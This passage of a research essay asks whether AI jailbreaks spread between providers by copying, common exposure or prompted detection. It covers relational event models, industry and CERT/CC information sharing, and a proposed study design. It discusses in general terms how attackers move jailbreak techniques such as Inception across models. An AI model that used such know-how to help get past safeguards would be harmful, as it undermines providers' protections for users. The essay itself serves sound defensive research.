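Fritz and colleagues tested the new model on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 individuals and 500 true events. On average, 4.8% of all events were false. An ordinary relational event model estimated one coefficient at 1.56 on average, when its true value was 2, and another at −0.39, when its true value was −0.5. Its 95% confidence interval for the second coefficient contained the true value in only 3.9% of the simulations. The new model's average estimates were 1.98 and −0.49, and its intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

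A few false events can bias the estimates this much because false events are equally likely for every pair, including pairs for which a true event is very unlikely. The ordinary model treats these events as true, so it underestimates the differences between pairs.

The correction made much less difference on real data. Fritz and colleagues analysed 4,362 clashes between armed groups in Syria and 2,489 encounters between students in a university dormitory. Their model classed about 1% of the clashes and 3% of the encounters as false, and the conclusions hardly changed. They recommend using the model to check ordinary results, which seems sensible. But nobody knows which events were really false, so only the simulations show that the correction works.

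The method's main assumption, that false events are purely random, is a poor fit for jailbreaks. Suppose true events have a baseline rate of 0.01 per day and each pair also produces 0.002 false reports per day. In the worked example, a record of X at C on day 10 follows two earlier cases, so the model gives it a 94% chance of being true. A record of Y at C, which has no earlier cases, gets only 83%. The model thus assigns a higher probability of being true to a report that follows others.

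With jailbreaks, a report that follows others may deserve more suspicion. After A announces that attackers have used X, staff at B will start looking for X and may see it where it isn't. These false reports would look like contagion, and the model would tend to count them as real. Making the rate of false reports depend on earlier cases would not easily fix this, because Fritz and colleagues explain that the model is not identifiable if the rates of true and false events depend on the same covariates. Their method does not deal with missing events either.

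### How providers hear about each other's jailbreaks

Staff at B can react to news from A only if it reaches them. The most direct channel is a voluntary agreement that the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives jailbreaks as one example of what they may share. Companies may use the information only for safety and security, which includes improving their safeguards and misuse detection.

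According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used the channel to share material ranging from security vulnerabilities to "jailbreak repositories". The exchange is confidential, and neither document states how many jailbreaks the companies have shared, when, or how soon after discovery. The Forum calls the first year's results promising, but it is assessing its own programme. xAI, Mistral AI and DeepSeek are not among the six companies, although the Forum plans to extend the sharing to other developers.

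Even members of the Frontier Model Forum have reasons to withhold information. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. Companies may therefore be least likely to share the jailbreaks that embarrass them most.

The CERT Coordination Center can reach companies outside the Forum, such as Mistral AI and DeepSeek. If each company had searched its logs for the Inception jailbreak on the day the centre notified it, they would have detected it in the order they were notified, regardless of the order in which attackers had targeted them.

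Incident-reporting laws usually require companies to report to a public authority, not to each other. The Forum explains that companies must report only events that meet defined criteria, so near misses and other minor incidents may never appear. It also warns that companies will interpret vague criteria differently and that short deadlines can produce premature, unreliable reports. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in narrow obligations, but both problems would matter to a researcher. Differences in interpretation would make some companies seem to have more jailbreaks than others, and premature reports would add false events. In any case, neither the other providers nor the researcher can learn from a report that stays with the authority.

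The newest proposal is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes rapid alert systems as essential. It also recognises the value of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", including between AI companies. However, it goes no further than recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A jailbreak that caused no serious incident would be covered only if it counted as one of the "precursor signals of serious harm" that the text also mentions.

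The Paris Call would also leave large gaps between companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta have not signed. Of the six companies in the Forum's pilot, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed as signatories. Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl lists nine of each. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the additional countries.

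| Channel | Who hears about a jailbreak | What leads to the message | What a researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | A member decides to share | General categories, but no dated cases |
| CERT Coordination Center | Companies that a tester names | A tester sends a report | A note, if the centre publishes one |
| Incident-reporting laws | Usually a public authority | An incident meets the legal criteria | Whatever the authority publishes |
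| Paris Call | Possibly governments and other AI companies | A serious incident or warning sign | Nothing yet |

### Why better sharing can make copying look more common

Sharing can both make B's records more accurate and strengthen its apparent link to A. In the earlier sequence, a post led attackers to use X at A and B on day 1, and B took 9 days to record it without any warning. If A had told B as soon as it recorded X on day 3, B could have searched its logs and found X on day 4.

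B's record is now only 3 days late. But it comes one day after A's instead of seven, so the count for X when B records it rises from 0.616 to 0.933. With a coefficient of 1, the hazard at B would be 2.54 times the baseline, up from 1.85. Detection of the technique spread from A to B, but the technique itself still did not.

Prompted detection is worse for the researcher than an ordinary reporting lag. If B's lags are unrelated to events at A, many of the resulting errors cancel out over a large number of techniques. But if A's records shorten B's lags, B's records tend to follow A's for every technique that attackers use at both. An increase in the contagion coefficient after the Forum's agreement took effect in 2025 could therefore mean that attackers were copying more or that companies were warning each other more.

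Sharing can also hide real copying. Suppose A's success doubles the rate at which attackers try X at B, but A's warning lets B improve its safeguards and halve the chance that each attempt succeeds. The hazard of a successful jailbreak at B is then the same as before, and the coefficient is 0. The warning has prevented some of the harm from contagion, but the researcher sees no sign of contagion. Because the Forum's agreement allows companies to improve both detection and safeguards, it could raise or lower the coefficient overall.

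Sharing dates of first use would solve part of the problem. When B finds X in its logs on day 4, its staff may also be able to see that X was first used there on day 1. If B shares that date, the researcher can put both cases on day 1, which removes the false appearance of copying from A to B. The date cannot show whether a post or an attacker brought X to B, but it keeps the researcher from mistaking A's warning for the cause.

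### Whether secrecy can rule out copying

Secrecy may seem to make it easier to tell copying from common cause. If provider A tells nobody about a jailbreak, nobody at provider B can have read about it, so a later case at B cannot be a copy of A's record. Secret cases could then show how often a technique appears at a second provider without copying. A researcher could subtract this rate from the rate after public cases and treat the difference as the effect of contagion.

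The argument works best for techniques that a provider's own testers discover. Suppose A's staff find X in an internal test, fix it and tell no one. If X appears at B a month later, somebody more likely found it independently, or both companies' testers and attackers drew on the same earlier work, than copied it from A. Ablon and Bogart similarly used a private group's secret exploits to estimate how often other people find the same software flaw.

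Even then, the comparison is not entirely fair, because internal testers may find more difficult techniques than attackers publish, and difficult techniques would appear at B less often even if nobody copied anything. The researcher would also need to confirm that A had not shared X through the Forum and that none of A's testers had tried X on another company's model.

The argument fails for malicious use because the person who got X to work at A knows that it worked, even if A reports nothing or its staff never noticed. That person can try it at B the same afternoon or share it with friends in a private chat. The most prolific account in Shen and colleagues' study moved prompts from OpenAI's models to Google's Bard without needing a record from either company.

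Secrecy excludes prompted detection if B's staff heard nothing about the case at A. It also means that attackers cannot have learned about X from an announcement by A. To exclude contagion altogether, a researcher would have to show that nobody involved in the case at A had any connection with the case at B, and A's secrecy makes that harder to check.

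## A study design that could tell the explanations apart

Providers' logs may contain information that public records lack, including the date when somebody first used a technique successfully. Suppose five providers share these dates and researchers follow 30 new techniques for two years. The researchers could then tell some of the explanations apart, if they decide in advance what each result would mean.

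### What to collect

For each technique-provider pair, the researchers need the dates of the first successful use and the first record, and they should also note when the provider's staff first heard of the technique from outside. Staff would have to search their old logs equally hard for all 30 techniques. If they searched only for those they had been warned about, prompted detection would affect both dates.

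The researchers also need to log outside events: every public post, paper or free tool about each technique, and every new model release. For each post, they should note which models it names and whether its author had already made the technique work at a provider. They have to search as carefully for posts about techniques that never spread as for posts about those that did, because otherwise publicity will seem to cause more spread than it does.

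The design requires a measure of how much attackers move between providers, such as the number of forum accounts that discuss both B's and C's models. This measure must use data from before the study, because one calculated from the study's own jailbreaks would be high wherever techniques had spread, whatever the reason. Testers should also measure how often each technique works at each provider, and repeat the tests after every model release.

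Counts of earlier events can be wrong at the start of a study. Boschi and Wit point out that these counts are zero for every pair on the first day, even if relevant events happened before then. The simplest remedy is to include only techniques that nobody is known to have used before the study began. People who cannot see the dates should decide which prompts count as the same technique, so that they do not group prompts into a neat sequence.

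### Three models of the same events

The researchers would fit three models, which differ in how they treat public posts:

Count model: hazard = λ₀(t) × exp[β × count(k, t)]

Post model: hazard = λ₀(t) × exp[β × count(k, t) + γ × post(k, t)]

Stratified model: hazard = λₖ(t) × exp[δ × exposure(k, j, t)]

The count is the number of providers that technique k has already reached, with older cases counting less. The post term is 0 until somebody publishes the technique, when it jumps and then fades. Exposure weights each earlier case by the number of attackers that its provider shares with the provider being modeled. All three models would also include the risk-set indicator, the provider's size and the technique's success rate at that provider.

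Suppose β is 1 in the count model and 0.2 in the post model. Each earlier case then multiplies the hazard by 1.2 instead of 2.7, so the posts account for most of the apparent contagion. But a post that followed from a success at A is part of the contagion, and adding it to the model hides a real effect. The researchers should fit the post model again using only posts by people who had not already succeeded at a provider.

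If β stays near 1, the posts in the log do not explain the pattern, but contagion, a private chat group or a difference in quality between techniques might. The result may also be unclear because posts and first uses increase together, as advertising and adoption did in the tetracycline data. β would then have a wide confidence interval in the post model, and a fall from 1 to 0.2 could be due to chance.

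The stratified model also allows for posts that nobody logged. Its coefficient δ measures a different quantity from β, so a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5 would not mean that half the contagion has disappeared. The test is whether δ is clearly above 0, although a δ near 0 would not rule out contagion that reaches all providers equally.

The study should fit each model twice, once with dates of first use and once with dates of first record. If β or δ is positive for first records but near 0 for first uses, warnings between providers probably produced the pattern.

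Egami's study of attacks on refugees shows how much such comparisons can reveal. He compared German counties where no neighbouring area had seen an attack in the previous month with counties where 27% had, weighted by distance. After he adjusted for little more than recent attacks, nearby attacks appeared to raise a county's risk of an attack by about 5 percentage points. The estimate fell to about 2 points when he also adjusted for differences between states and local conditions, and to less than 1 point, with a confidence interval that included 0, when he added a general time trend. His placebo test detected bias in every model except the last. A study of jailbreaks could use the same test if the providers also shared daily counts of use.

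### Techniques that do not work

Techniques that fail at a provider can help test whether the links between providers measure copying. Suppose technique X works at provider B but not at D, and C shares many attackers with D. Nobody can have seen X succeed at D, so C's link to D should not raise the hazard of X at C. The researchers can assign D a made-up success on the day testers first tried X there, then calculate C's exposure to it. If this false exposure predicts the next case as well as real exposure does, the link is measuring something other than copying, perhaps that C's users read the same forums as everyone else.

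The check is imperfect because an attacker who fails at D may try X at C next. But in Chen and colleagues' online game, players hardly ever reused attacks that had failed against them.

A similar check can detect false reports. If repeated tests show that X does not work at D, but D's staff report successful uses of X soon after A announces a case, the announcement is affecting the reports. The researchers should then put less trust in other records that follow announcements.

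### Running the events backwards

Another check is *time-reversed analysis*, which fits the same model to the data in reverse order. If lasting similarity between providers explained the pattern, later records would "predict" earlier ones. Rubineau, Noh and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Pathways of Peer Influence on Major Choice* to study whether students moved towards science and technology if they spent time with peers whose parents worked in those fields. The 1,260 students, at 14 American universities, named their intended subject at the start of the autumn term and again about ten weeks later.

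If peers influence one another, they become more alike over time. When the time order of the data is reversed, they become less alike, so the coefficient should change sign. If undecided students instead choose a wider mix of friends and also change subject more often, the pattern is the same in both directions and the coefficient should keep its sign. In the study, the coefficient was 2.173 forwards and −3.206 backwards, which is consistent with influence. Rubineau and colleagues call this a negative test because it can reject an apparent influence but cannot establish a real one. For example, a popular science class could change students' friends and then their plans, which could produce the same change of sign without peer influence.

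In *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) proved that a version of the method finds the right direction in certain linear models when only one series influences the other. In their simulations, it also avoided nearly all the false findings that measurement noise caused in standard methods. But it still produced false findings when a hidden common cause drove both series. A post about a jailbreak that reached A's users on Monday and B's on Wednesday could be such a cause.

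First records create a further difficulty, because the coefficient may not change sign when the order is reversed, even if attackers do copy. Suppose that B and C share attackers, A shares few with either, and each provider is equally likely to be first. If X starts at B or C, copying gives the other of the two a 62% chance of being next. If it starts at A, B and C are equally likely to follow. In the reversed sequences, a case at B or C that now comes first is followed by one at the other of the two 57% of the time. Both figures are above the 50% expected without copying.

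Contagion would therefore produce a positive coefficient in both directions, and only its size would differ. Reliably distinguishing 62% from 57% would require data on more than a thousand techniques. Time reversal is better suited to daily counts of use, which can rise and fall, than to first records.

### What happens after a fix

A fix at A offers a more direct test, because a quick one should lower B's hazard under contagion but not under common exposure.

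Suppose the hazard at B is normally 0.01 per day, and copying multiplies it by 2.7 for as long as X works at A. The chance that X succeeds at B within 30 days is then 30% if A fixes the flaw after 3 days and 56% if A takes 30 days. If a post multiplies the hazard by 2.7 for the whole month instead, the chance is 56% in both cases. To detect the difference between 30% and 56% reliably at a single provider B, researchers would need about 55 techniques that A fixed quickly and 55 that it fixed slowly. Following four other providers would reduce the number, but not by a factor of four, because the same technique's outcomes at different providers are correlated.

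A's fix may not lower B's hazard even if the technique spreads by contagion. Attackers may already know how to use X by the time A responds, especially if they copy as quickly as the players in the online game. Attackers who can no longer use A may also move to B. If enough of them move to keep B's hazard at 2.7 times its normal level, the chance remains 56%, the same as with a post.

A fall in B's hazard is not conclusive either, because A may have warned B when it fixed the flaw, and B may have improved its own safeguards. The researchers need the dates of any warnings and of any changes to B's safeguards, and should give most weight to cases in which B made no changes.

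Companies also do not choose at random which flaws to fix first. If A gives priority to techniques that are widely shared on social media, the techniques it fixes quickly will also tend to have high hazards at B, so fixing a flaw will seem to make it spread.

### Warning some providers before others

Staggered disclosure, in which some providers hear of a technique before others, could help with this last problem. CERT/CC, for example, notified X about Inception a month after most of the other companies. If the order of warnings is unrelated to how fast a technique is spreading, it works as a natural experiment. Researchers can compare techniques that A was warned about early with those it was warned about late, and see whether B's hazard differs.

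Researchers can also use staggered warnings to measure prompted detection. If records increase at warned providers but first uses do not, the warnings have changed only what staff notice.

Companies are unlikely to be notified in random order. A tester may report a technique first to the company where it works best, and CERT/CC may have notified X late because it learned late that Grok was affected. A coordinator who cannot contact every company at once could choose the order at random. Delaying warnings for the study would leave users exposed for longer, which would be hard to justify for a dangerous technique.

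Research on ordinary software flaws gives some idea of how disclosure affects attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that became public immediately with flaws that the finder first reported privately. According to their article for LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner.

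If jailbreaks behave similarly, a public post will make the first records at several providers appear earlier and closer together, even if it causes no additional misuse in the long run. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws, so a single coefficient for all posts may be too simple. Their comparison was observational, and flaws that people publish immediately may differ from those they report privately.

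Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, examined patches as well as publication. They used 14 honeypots to count attacks on 328 randomly selected flaws during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, so nearly all contact with them is suspicious.

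In a comparison of average changes, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per day (standard error 0.33). Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48 (standard error 0.24), while patching a secret one added 0.25 (standard error 0.20). But in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, patching a public flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks per day. A further model, which accounted for the time since publication and patching, predicted a reduction of about 31 attacks per day. That is hard to believe, because public, unpatched flaws attracted an average of only 0.45. The results may depend so much on the method because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

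Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches helped attackers develop their tools. This is probably less of a problem for AI providers, which can change a model on their own servers without giving anyone the code. Their fixes also take effect for all users at once, whereas many computer owners are slow to install patches. Still, a provider that describes a jailbreak when it announces a fix could lead people to try it elsewhere, so the log of public posts should include these announcements.

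### Whether 30 techniques are enough

With five providers, at most three records of each technique can be informative in the stratified model. Thirty techniques therefore yield at most 90 informative records, and they yield that many only if every technique reaches at least four providers.

Suppose each event is as informative as the choice between C and D in the earlier example, where a δ of 1 gave C a 62% chance. With 90 events, the standard error of δ would be about 0.44, and the study would have about a 62% chance of detecting a δ of 1 at the usual 5% level. With 45 events, the chance would be 36%. An 80% chance would take about 136 events, or at least 46 techniques. These figures are optimistic because they assume exact dates and a model with no other coefficients.

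Schecter and Quintane (2021), in *The Power, Accuracy, and Precision of the Relational Event Model*, found good power in most of their simulations, but also accuracy problems that were sometimes severe. These general results are a poor guide to such a small study. Even *Refining Relational Event Models* (2026), which compares ways of deciding which terms matter, used simulated sequences of 100 to 6,400 events.

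The researchers should therefore simulate their own study before they collect any data. *Simulating Relational Event History Data* (Lakdawala, Mulder and Leenders, 2024) describes a suitable procedure and provides software for it. The procedure calculates every pair's rate from the chosen coefficients, draws the time until the next event, picks a pair with probability proportional to its rate, updates the history, and repeats. The rates change only when an event occurs, so the researchers would also have to update them on the day of each post or fix.

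Researchers could simulate one set of sequences with only contagion, another with only public posts, and others with a shared weakness or prompted detection. They would then add realistic reporting lags, remove some posts from the log, and fit all three models to each sequence. To plan the fix test, they could change only the date of A's fix. If the models often indicate contagion in sequences that contain only posts, the study needs more techniques or better data.

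### How to read the results

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| β is positive in the count model but near 0 in the post model, and δ is near 0 | Common exposure | Authors may have written the posts because of a success at A |
| β and δ are positive for dates of first use, false exposure has no effect, and quick fixes at A lower the hazard at B when B changes nothing | Contagion through shared attackers | A forum used by customers of both companies may have lost interest after the fix |
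| β or δ is positive for dates of first record but near 0 for dates of first use | Prompted detection | Staff may have dated the first uses wrongly |
| Success rates predict where techniques appear, β and δ are near 0, and finders say they worked independently | Shared weakness | Some finders may not remember or admit where they got the idea |
| β is positive even in the post model, but δ is near 0 | Undecided | Contagion may reach all providers equally, or the log may lack important posts |
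| δ is positive, but quick fixes at A do not lower the hazard at B | Undecided | Attackers may already know the technique or move to B, or a forum may serve users of both |
| Real and false exposure predict new cases equally well | Undecided | The link may reflect what users read or how popular a provider is |
| The confidence intervals include both no effect and a large one | Undecided | There are too few events |
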